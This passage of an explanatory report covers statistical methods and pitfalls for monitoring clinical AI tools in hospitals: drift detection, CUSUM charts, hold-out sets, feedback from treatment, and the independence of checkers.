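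Input monitoring detected a problem at Clalit Health Services in Israel. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes a Clalit model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay in the next year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's most recent result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the LDH values. Staff traced it to a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March.

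The shift was gradual because the model used each patient's last result, which stayed the same until the patient was tested again. The amiodarone reminder in Boston faded slowly for a similar reason. To measure the effect, the researchers reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, risk scores would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. For most patients, the error probably wouldn't have changed when a nurse called.

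The alarm had therefore detected a real shift in the data, but one that barely affected the predictions. The same shift in a more important input could have made them much worse. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the relation between such changes and a model's performance highly unpredictable. A hospital that tests all 48 inputs every month at the usual 5% significance level should also expect two or three false alarms a month.

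Input monitoring can also miss a large decline in a tool's performance. The replacement language model described earlier assumes a typical weight, say 80 kg, when the chart has no recent one. Monitoring the inputs wouldn't detect this, because the charts haven't changed. The average dose may not change either, if the patients without a recent weight average about 80 kg. Only a check on the distribution of doses would show that unusually many are exactly 80 mg. If a new guideline makes the assistant's recommendations outdated, its inputs and outputs both look the same as last year, and only someone who compares the recommendations with the guideline will find the problem.

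Some faults appear only when a hospital links different kinds of data. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. They logged its activity for 212 admissions with MedLog, a standard they propose for recording each use of medical AI. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON predicted lower risk when their last laboratory results were older. Doctors at the bedside would have had no way to notice this, because it made warnings less likely.

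Results are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late. Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier result as a warning sign, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. In the hypothetical hospitals at the start, the same sepsis alert had a PPV of 20% where 7% of patients had sepsis and about 6% where 2% did. One method in Andersen and colleagues' review corrects for this by dividing PPV by the share of patients with the disease. That gives 2.9 in the first hospital and 3.2 in the second, so most of the difference disappears. Treatment prompted by an alert can also change results, and this is harder to correct for.

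### The CUSUM chart

Even when a tool hasn't changed, its weekly results vary. With 20 reviews a week and a steady unsafe rate of 2%, about two thirds of weeks contain no unsafe recommendations, but about 6% contain at least two, an observed rate of 10% or more. A hospital that investigated each of those weeks would do so about three times a year for a tool that hadn't deteriorated.

Feng and colleagues recommend adapting the control chart, which factories used to detect problems with defective parts. A control chart tracks a statistic over time and raises an alarm when that statistic leaves its normal range. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart suits slow declines because it adds up evidence from one case to the next.

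The hospital first chooses an acceptable unsafe rate, p₀, and a rate it wants to detect, p₁. Here they are 2% and 4%. The total S starts at zero and changes after each reviewed case:

S (new) = max(0, S (old) + w)

For an unsafe case, w = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) = ln 2 = 0.693

For a safe case, w = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) = ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0206

Each w is the logarithm of the probability of that case's result at a 4% unsafe rate divided by its probability at a 2% rate. An unsafe case is twice as likely at 4%, so it adds a lot to the total, S, while a safe case is only slightly less likely, so it subtracts a little. S never falls below zero, so years of good results can't build up a large negative total that would hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when S reaches 4.

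It takes about 34 safe cases to cancel one unsafe one. At a 2% unsafe rate, an unsafe case turns up about every 50 cases, so the total usually has time to return to zero. At 4%, one turns up about every 25 cases, and the total climbs. Its average rise per case is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079

At that pace, the total takes roughly 500 reviewed cases to get from 0 to 4, which is 25 weeks at 20 reviews a week. This slightly overestimates the average wait, which is closer to 410 cases because the total can't go below zero. Individual waits vary widely.

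Larger declines show up much faster. If the unsafe rate jumps to 10%, the alarm sounds after about 80 cases, or four weeks. The chart also detects a tool that was bad from the start, because it compares the tool with a fixed limit, not its own past. A chart that detected only change would miss a tool that had been unsafe 4% of the time since installation.

### Delay against false alarms

A lower alarm level shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the same chart at 20 reviews a week.

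| Alarm level | Wait after the unsafe rate rises to 4% | Time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 cases, or 14 weeks | 3,300 cases, or 3 years |
| 4 | 410 cases, or 20 weeks | 10,000 cases, or 10 years |
| 5 | 530 cases, or 27 weeks | 28,000 cases, or 27 years |

Raising the alarm level by one delays the warning by about six weeks and roughly triples the time between false alarms. For a single tool, level 3 looks like the better choice, since getting the warning six weeks earlier is worth one unnecessary investigation every three years. A hospital with 100 such charts would get a false alarm about every 12 days at level 3 and about every five weeks at level 4.

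Reviewing more cases each week shortens the wait without this trade-off. At 100 reviews a week, 410 cases take four weeks instead of 20. But at five minutes each, the reviews take more than eight hours a week instead of under two, and the hospital gets five times as many false alarms a year unless it also raises the alarm level.

Rarer errors take longer to detect. If the acceptable unsafe rate is 0.5% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 1%, the same rough calculation shows that it must review about 2,000 cases, which takes about two years at 20 a week. Many hospitals would consider 1% far too high for a blood thinner, so a small weekly sample gives almost no useful warning of the most dangerous errors.

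These calculations also assume that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly mark 2% of safe recommendations as unsafe, a true unsafe rate of 2% is measured as about 4%, and the chart triggers an alarm within months even though the tool hasn't changed. The hospital can avoid this by measuring the baseline with the same reviewers and instructions, or by having a second clinician confirm each unsafe grade. Seasonal changes can also trigger the alarm, for example when a winter wave of infections makes a tool's cases harder. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected seasonal level and charting only the difference from it.

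### What small numbers can't show

A long run without any unsafe recommendations is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This rule gives the earlier figure for checking an AI judge, where 3,000 reviewed cases with no unsafe output put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One unsafe case among the 3,000 raises that limit to about 0.16%.

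At 20 reviews a week, reviewing 3,000 cases takes almost three years. By then the vendor may have replaced the language model twice, so the 0.1% would be an average over several tools.

Small hospitals have too few cases to reach these numbers quickly. If the assistant makes only ten recommendations a week, clinicians would need nearly a year to collect 500 cases and almost six years to collect 3,000, even if they reviewed every one.

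Large hospitals have the same problem when they check one group of patients separately. If one in 20 enoxaparin recommendations is for a patient with weak kidneys, a random sample of 20 a week contains about one of them, and collecting 500 takes nearly ten years. The large hospital can instead have clinicians review every recommendation for these patients. About 100 of its 2,000 weekly recommendations are for them, so it would have 500 cases in five weeks. The small hospital has only one such case every two weeks, and changing how it samples can't increase that number.

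Sepsis alerts are just as hard to assess in small groups. In the earlier example, the alert caught 8 of 20 younger patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 40%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The alert could be missing four out of five of these patients or performing as well as it does in everyone else.

### Pooling hospitals

Hospitals that use the same tool can combine their reviews. If ten hospitals each review 20 recommendations a week, they have 500 cases in two and a half weeks. Pooling is the best way to detect deterioration caused by a change in the vendor's software, because the change affects all ten hospitals. It also lets hospitals measure how the tool performs for small groups of patients. If 50 hospitals each review one kidney patient's case a week, they have 500 cases in ten weeks.

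Pooling works badly when only one hospital has the problem. If the unsafe rate doubles at one of the ten, the pooled rate rises from 2% to only 2.2%. A pooled CUSUM chart with an alarm threshold of 4 would take about six months to signal, somewhat longer than that hospital's own chart. The pooled chart also gives a false alarm about once a year, and its alarms don't show which hospital to investigate.

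The pooled unsafe rate can also change when each hospital's rate stays the same. Suppose hospital A has an unsafe rate of 1% and hospital B, which has sicker patients, has a rate of 4%. If each supplies half the reviews, the pooled rate is 2.5%. If B's share grows to three quarters, the pooled rate rises to 3.25%.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared central and site-level monitoring in a simulation. The tool they monitored uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They treated four sources of scans as four hospitals and gave each its own monitoring program, or "agent". Each program compared the latest batch of predictions with a reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.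 This comparison did not require patient outcomes.

The researchers then altered some of the predictions at random and counted how often each method noticed.

| Monitoring method | Altered batches detected | False alarms on normal batches | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor for all sites | 55% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Site monitors, each using all sites' data as the reference | 90% | 35% | 0.72 |
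| Site monitors, each using its own site's development data | 86% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Site monitors, each using its own first batch after installation | 66% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Site monitors that start from all sites' data and adapt to their own | 82% | 21% | 0.74 |

The F1 score combines the share of altered batches detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Every site-level method had a higher F1 score than the central monitor, but the central monitor had the fewest false alarms. Comparing a hospital with all the others produced the most false alarms, probably because its patients differ from the average even when nothing has changed. A new hospital has no development data of its own, so the adapting method is the realistic choice for most hospitals. However, its reference can adapt to a tool's decline if the decline is slow enough to avoid an alarm, and the simulation may understate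 this weakness.

The evidence is thin. Two of the four sites had only 11 and 14 patients in their reference sets, and the results varied so much between runs that the ranking could easily change with other data. The researchers also altered the predictions directly, so the study tests whether a monitor detects changes in the outputs rather than declines in their quality.

A more useful idea in the study is to count how many sites raise an alarm at the same time. If all ten hospitals' monitors go off in the same week, the vendor's software is the first thing to check, but if only one does, that hospital's staff should look for a local cause, such as a new scanner. Counting alarms keeps the local detail that is lost when data are pooled, though it doesn't help a hospital too small to raise a reliable alarm of its own.

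### From an alarm to a decision

After an alarm, the hospital must decide whether to keep using the tool, and often whether to accept a new version that the developer offers as a fix. A group at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden designed AEGIS, a system that assesses these two questions separately. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026, and describes AEGIS as supporting decisions that remain with manufacturers and regulators.

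In their preprint, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, demonstrate the system on a sepsis model. They retrained the model whenever new patients arrived and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients, whom they never used for training. The first of these rules to apply decides what happens to the new version:

| Decision | Condition in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
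| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

Comparing each version with the first approved version is a good safeguard. Without it, each version could be one point worse than the last, adding up to a ten-point decline after ten updates.

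A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use falls below the 65% floor on new patients, if it does clearly worse on them than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. An approval and an alarm can therefore occur together, when the old version is failing and the new one is ready. A rejection with an alarm is the most serious combination, because no version is then safe to use. The hospital would then need staff who can do the work without the tool.

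The researchers ran 11 rounds. The first six used ordinary patients from one hospital, and they designed the other five to trigger particular decisions.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision | Alarm about the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients | 72.3–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
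| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted inputs | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with distorted inputs and many reversed diagnoses | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The approval in round 8 is inconsistent with AEGIS's rules. The version in round 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first version's 72.3%, but AEGIS approved the version in round 8, which was 2.6 points below. The thresholds also leave a gap, since a batch in which 80% of the inputs have shifted is too extreme for conditional approval but not extreme enough for the alarm. Problems like these are easy to fix, but they show that someone has to test the monitoring software as carefully as the tool it monitors.

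The second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, used real differences between patients. The score was the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap with an expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The fixed test set contained 200 scans, all from patients who had already been treated. AEGIS rejected the first two versions, which were trained on little data, and approved the next five, two of them with an alarm.

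The researchers had meanwhile begun to add scans from before surgery. The first 200 raised the score on the fixed test set to 0.742, but the score fell to between 0.698 and 0.723 as they added more, and AEGIS rejected all five remaining versions. Over the same period, the score on the new batches of scans from before surgery rose from 0.836 to 0.931. A fixed test set measures performance only on the kinds of patient it contains. The rejections therefore make sense for a hospital that uses the software after treatment, but they may have blocked an improvement for one that mostly scans patients before surgery.

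Some of those rejections may also have been due to chance. The standard deviation of scores between patients was about 0.3, and the first rejected version in that series scored only 0.019 below the approved one. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for samples smaller than about 500, but they judged these versions on 200 scans without using any.

### How much hospitals have tested on live care

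AEGIS, presented as a proof of concept, ran entirely on stored data. The breast cancer study and Feng and colleagues' CUSUM example were both simulations. In the CUSUM example, the chart detected a change in a hypothetical blood pressure model after five patients.

Clalit's monitoring ran in live care and detected the new test kit, but the researchers calculated the kit's effect on predictions afterwards. The Bern study also followed live care. It found that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and that these early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital therefore stopped sending doctors alerts during that hour.

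Andersen and colleagues searched for every published method of monitoring clinical AI up to November 2023 and found 39 sources with enough detail. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical care. The most common measures were familiar ones such as sensitivity and PPV, and the sources gave few arguments for choosing them. The only guideline had little detail on which statistics to use. The reviewers found that public agencies stress the importance of monitoring but leave hospitals to work out the methods.

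The number of sources almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2023, so more live tests have probably appeared since. One obstacle is a lack of suitable public data. Publishers of medical records often shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, and Feng and colleagues point out that this blurs the changes over time that a monitor is supposed to detect.

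## When treatment hides whether the recommendation was right

To monitor a tool's results, a hospital has to know which of the tool's recommendations were right. It can't always judge a warning by whether the predicted event happened, because the warning is meant to help doctors prevent that event. If doctors prevent sepsis after an alert, the record contains an alert and no sepsis, just as it does after a false alarm.

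Suppose an alert fires for 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 inpatients. Without early treatment, 300 of the 1,000 would develop sepsis, and so would 200 of the other 9,000. Doctors treat all the flagged patients early, which prevents 150 of the 300 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 700 | 850 |
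| Other patients who develop sepsis | 200 | 200 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The software is identical in both columns. The general relation is:

Observed PPV = true PPV × (1 − share of cases that treatment prevents)

Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a tool is, the faster it appears to deteriorate. If treatment prevented 80% of the cases, PPV would fall to 6%, and the hospital might switch off an alert that spares 240 patients from sepsis.

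The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the tool gets worse, so that only 200 of 1,000 flagged patients would develop sepsis untreated. Doctors also trust it less and treat fewer flagged patients, so they prevent only a quarter of those cases. The other 150 patients develop sepsis, and the observed PPV is still 15%. A CUSUM chart of PPV would stay flat while the tool's true PPV fell by a third.

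Alerts can also raise the observed PPV by prompting the orders that make a patient count as septic, as may have happened in the 2026 study of Epic's sepsis models. A hospital therefore can't assume that the observed PPV is always too low.

Doctors' corrections hide the dosing assistant's errors. If it recommends twice the right dose of enoxaparin and the doctor halves the dose, the patient is unlikely to bleed, and a count of bleeds won't include the mistake. The count may not rise until doctors stop checking or an agent places the orders itself.

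### Retraining on altered records

When a model's performance drops, developers often retrain it on recent records. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients had similar pulse and blood results. In the original model's training records, 30% of such patients developed sepsis, but in the new records only 15% did. The retrained model therefore estimates their risk at 15%. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, the alert stops firing for these patients, doctors no longer treat them early, and 300 of the next 1,000 develop sepsis.

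The 15% risk is accurate for patients who get early treatment, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs early treatment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results.

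| What the hospital does | Simulated effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model's specificity fell by 39%, from 80% to about 49%, false alarms would rise from 200 to about 510 per 1,000 patients without the condition.

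The second row matters most for a hospital with many tools, because it shows how one tool can alter the records another learns from. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changes which patients die. The new mortality model is then trained on records already altered by another tool, even though the mortality model itself has never influenced anyone's care.

These losses are simulated, and real ones depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly start tracking which patients a model's predictions affected. This is worth doing even at a hospital that never retrains its models, because most ways of correcting for the problem depend on that record.

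### When better accuracy means more harm

Whether a model's accuracy rises or falls doesn't reliably show whether it is helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and reserves treatment for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit.

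Here is the example with illustrative survival rates and equal numbers of both kinds of patient:

| | Survival, slow-growing tumour | Survival, fast-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. This makes the model's pessimistic predictions come true, so its AUROC improves.

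A sepsis alert instead directs extra treatment to high-risk patients, so AUROC tends to fall if the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors also show that a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if its use changes no outcomes. Under the aggregate limit suggested earlier, between 7% and 13% of patients with a stated risk of 10% should develop sepsis. Their result is a problem for that limit because an alert that everyone ignores could meet it indefinitely.

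The proofs cover a simplified case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Sepsis care never fit those conditions, so a hospital can't tell benefit from harm by the rise or fall of AUROC alone. The simplified case still shows that accuracy after installation can't prove a tool is safe.

### Other faults in the ground truth

Even when treatment doesn't change the outcome, the hospital may record it late, record it wrongly or never look for it.

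Some outcomes take months or years to appear. A patient on too low a dose of apixaban may have a stroke a year later, or never. Unless that happens, the record looks the same as that of a patient on the right dose. If a hospital compares this month's patients with last year's, this month's will seem to do better because they have had less time to have a stroke. A fair comparison follows both groups for the same length of time, so the hospital has to wait that long for an answer.

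Diagnoses often come from billing codes, which staff assign for payment, usually after the patient has gone home. If coders record only 120 of the 150 sepsis cases among flagged patients, the measured PPV drops from 15% to 12%. If a new coding rule later captures the other 30, the alert appears to improve. The alert can also influence the code, because a doctor who sees it may be more likely to write "sepsis" in the notes.

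A clinician's reading is a poor reference for checking a tool if the clinician has already seen the tool's answer, as the radiologists had in the 14-hospital study of the bleed detector. Feng and colleagues describe an update of a model that predicts delirium (acute confusion) in intensive care. Because the diagnosis is partly subjective, the people assessing patients had to work without seeing the model's predictions. That is feasible for a one-off update, but in daily practice the doctor who makes the diagnosis is usually the one the tool is supposed to inform.

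Patients without an alert often get no tests. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias, and they first studied it in diagnostic tests whose result determined who had a biopsy. Suppose the hospital diagnoses only 100 of the 200 sepsis cases that the alert missed. With 150 recorded cases among flagged patients, the measured sensitivity is 150 ÷ 250, or 60%. This matches the true figure only because the case counts for flagged and unflagged patients are both too low by half. If either error changed, so would the measured sensitivity. To find the missing cases, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients without alerts. About one in 45 of them has sepsis, so it would need to test about 450 patients to find ten.

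Doctors also choose when to consult a tool. If they first ask the dosing assistant only about difficult patients and later ask about simple ones too, its rate of unsafe recommendations falls even if the software hasn't improved. A pooled rate shifts in the same way when the mix of hospitals changes.

### What each remedy can answer

| Remedy | Can answer | Can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool silently | How accurate is it when nobody acts on it? | Do the alerts help patients? |
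| Withholding some alerts at random | How accurate are the alerts, and do they help? | What happens to patients the hospital never withholds alerts from? |
| Statistical adjustment | Has accuracy changed, if the records contain the reasons for treatment? | Do the records contain them? |
| Judging whether the advice was reasonable | Did it fit what was known at the time? | Would the patient have become ill? |
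| Comparing sites or start dates | Did patients do better with the tool? | Which alerts were right? |

Silent running, the shadow mode in which Kaiser plans to start, is the easiest of these to justify because it doesn't change care. Analysts later compare the hidden scores with what happened. But doctors still treat patients on their own judgment, and if they would have prevented 60 of the 300 sepsis cases without an alert, the silent tool's PPV is 24% rather than 30%. The 24% figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the alert, because it counts only the cases that ordinary care fails to prevent.

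The method stops working once the alert goes live. A hospital can still run a new version silently beside the old one before each update, but doctors are then acting on the old version's alerts. In the 2026 study of Epic's sepsis models, the old model ran silently while the new one was live, so the new model's alerts could have raised or lowered its measured accuracy.

### Withholding alerts at random

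A hospital can test a live tool by hiding a random share of its alerts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares such a hold-out set to a clinical trial. Suppose the hospital withholds 100 of the 1,000 alerts, and doctors don't spot the danger themselves. About 30 of those 100 patients develop sepsis, compared with about 135 of the 900 whose doctors saw the alert. The hospital learns that the true PPV is still about 30% and that showing the alert halves the risk. It can also safely retrain the model on the 100 records from the withheld alerts.

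If 100 alerts are withheld, about 15 patients develop sepsis that an alert would have prevented. Withholding only 50 halves that number but widens the 95% confidence interval for PPV from 22–40% to 19–44%. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the size of the holdout set as something to optimize, because the set must be large enough to train an accurate model, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of a score.

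The ethical objection is that the hospital has information suggesting a patient is in danger and hides it from her doctor. She bears the risk for the benefit of later patients, and may never have agreed to it. Feng and colleagues note that hospital quality improvement typically considers only minor variations on standard care, and withholding a sepsis warning is hard to call minor.

The argument for a hold-out set is partly that many alerts have never been shown to help anyone, and that they also cause harm, such as unnecessary antibiotics, which patients in the set avoid. The alternatives can also cause harm. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) stresses that a hospital has to choose between never updating its model, updating it without a hold-out set and updating it with one. Never updating the model leaves later patients with an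 increasingly outdated one. Updating it without a hold-out set may leave them with one that rates patients as low-risk because earlier alerts protected similar people. The paper still requires that withholding scores cause no unacceptable risk and that it respect patients' autonomy and justice.

Randomly withholding an alert is a fair test if no one has yet shown that the alert helps. Once a good trial has shown that it prevents sepsis, withholding it for patients with a 30% risk is very hard to defend. The hospital could then withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would learn nothing about patients with high scores.

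### Statistical adjustment

If withholding alerts is unacceptable, the hospital can use the patients whom doctors chose not to treat. These patients aren't typical, so analysts weight each one by 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients fall into two groups.

| | Moderately ill | Very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 500 | 500 |
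| Risk of sepsis if untreated | 10% | 50% |
| Untreated patients | 400 | 50 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 40 | 25 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 10 |
| Weighted cases | 50 | 250 |

Among the 450 untreated patients, 65 develop sepsis, or 14%. The weighted total is 300 cases, which recovers the true PPV of 30%.

However, 250 of those 300 cases come from only 25 people. Suppose doctors left these 50 very ill patients untreated because they looked better than their charts suggested, and their real risk was 20%. Then ten of them develop sepsis, the weighted total is 150, and the estimate is 15%, no better than the uncorrected figure. If doctors treated every very ill patient, there would be no untreated ones to weight. Hospitals get closer to treating all of them as the tool becomes more accurate and doctors trust it more.

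Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid the weights by following only untreated patients and comparing those with similar scores. It then matters less that most untreated patients have low scores. The method is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that the record contains everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The other is that doctors may use facts outside the record, but the resulting distortion stays the same over time. For example, untreated patients with a score of 30% might develop sepsis only 20% of the time, because doctors spot and treat the sickest. If the 20% later falls to 12%, the eight-point drop is real, provided doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way.

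In the simulations, doctors' heavy trust in the tool substantially delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because doctors had treated nearly all of them. Trust made little difference when risks also changed among low-risk patients. In the worst case, where doctors changed how they chose patients just as the tool deteriorated, the method's power to detect the decline dropped by 30%. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the tool got worse.

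The paper's own test on real records suggests that a single disruption can also change both the patients and the treatment decisions, without any doctor noticing a fault in the tool. The test simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart began climbing in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs.

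In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) asked whether a decline could be detected sooner with randomised data. In their simulation, a model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and doctors can respond by booking a follow-up appointment. They changed the patients' risks after the 500th patient and set each chart's false alarm rate at 10% over 4,000 patients.

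A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk rose in all patients, because PPV had already dropped when the model went live, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. The best chart that corrected for treatment tested for any group of patients whose predicted risk was more extreme than their real risk. It consistently outperformed charts of average PPV and of PPV within chosen groups. However, an alarm from it may reflect a fault that affects only a very small group or that was there from the start.

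Randomising patients sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe. With the best chart, ordinary records worked about as well as randomised ones. This is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise, but the simulated records contained every patient characteristic that influenced both treatment and outcome, and real records may not.

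Another approach is to keep a model trained on patients from before the tool was introduced and use it to predict what would have happened without the tool. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out when this is valid. If the old model predicts 300 sepsis cases among flagged patients and 150 occur, the tool may have prevented the other 150. But the old model can drift too. If patients have become healthier since its training, it will predict too many cases and make the tool look more effective than it is.

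### Judging the advice instead of the result

A reviewer can judge within days whether a recommendation was reasonable given what was known at the time. This suits the dosing assistant well because the outcome of a single case is weak evidence about the dose. A patient on the correct dose of apixaban can still bleed, and one on half the correct dose may never have a stroke. The reviewer should see the chart as it stood when the assistant answered, because knowing that the patient bled makes almost any dose look too high.

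The method works less well for risk scores. One patient's outcome can't show whether a stated risk of 30% was right. Reviewers can judge whether the patient's condition justified a doctor's visit, though they will sometimes disagree with one another. Their judgment is also limited by current medical knowledge. If a tool detected an early sign of sepsis that doctors don't yet recognise, reviewers might mark its best alerts as unreasonable.

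### Comparing hospitals and start dates

A hospital can check whether patients are better off by comparing results before and after it installs the tool. In the example, sepsis cases fall from 500 to 350. A mild winter or a change in billing codes could produce the same drop, so the comparison is much stronger if several hospitals start at different times, preferably in random order. The hospitals still waiting show what happens without the tool in the same season, but this comparison ends once they have all started.

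Changes to the alert threshold also make it possible to check whether acting on a prediction helps patients, without hiding any alerts. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a 12% predicted risk, who might get treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The method compares such patients before and after the change. It estimates the effect of being above the threshold, not of the treatment itself, because doctors don't always follow the rule. It also can't show whether patients with a 60% risk benefit, since they are above both thresholds.

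## What makes a checker independent

An independent checker is a body or system that checks a tool without depending on the tool's developer or deployer for money, data, technology or permission to report. A hospital that checks its own tool by comparing results before and after installation chooses which months to compare and whether to share the findings outside the hospital. If it has spent heavily on the tool, outsiders have reason to doubt both choices, even when the staff are honest.

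Software engineers have a similar arrangement, called independent verification and validation, for programs whose failure would have serious consequences. JDN's *Definition of IV&V*, from Malaysia's government digital agency, requires the checking organisation to be "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer. The National Academies describe independence as the checking team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint". A checker of clinical tools also needs its own access to data, because the hospital controls the patient records that show how a tool performs.

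### Four lines of independence

| Line | What to ask | The dosing assistant's checker isn't independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Money and employment | Who pays the checker, and who can dismiss it? | The vendor can cancel its contract after a bad report |
| Access to data | Who chooses the cases it sees? | The hospital sends only the recommendations that doctors accepted |
| Technology | Which data, models and assumptions does it share with the tool? | It runs on the same language model |
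| Freedom to report and to stop a tool | Whom can it tell, and can it switch the tool off? | It needs the vendor's consent to publish |

A checker can be independent in some ways and not in others. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model worked at the institution that used it, so they weren't financially independent of the deployer. But they had the full records, used their own definition of sepsis and published a damaging result. Findings from a university group with its own grant are of little use if the vendor picks the cases, even though the group looks more independent. A government laboratory with public funding, access to every record and the power to shut a tool down could still miss the tool's worst errors if it checks for them with the same language model the tool uses.

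### When the tool and the checker fail together

The value of technical independence can be calculated. Suppose the tool and the checker are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of cases. If their errors are related, the share is higher:

Both wrong = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the error rates of the tool and the checker, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the tool and checker always fail on the same cases. If both error rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both fail on a given case is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

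For 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Errors the checker catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 280 | 720 | 720 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 820 | 180 | 180 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the checker's sensitivity is 45% instead of 90%. Staff can't detect this from the share of alarms that are correct, which is half in every row, or from the checker's overall accuracy, which is 90% in every row. They might even prefer the worse checker, since it interrupts them 900 times instead of 1,800.

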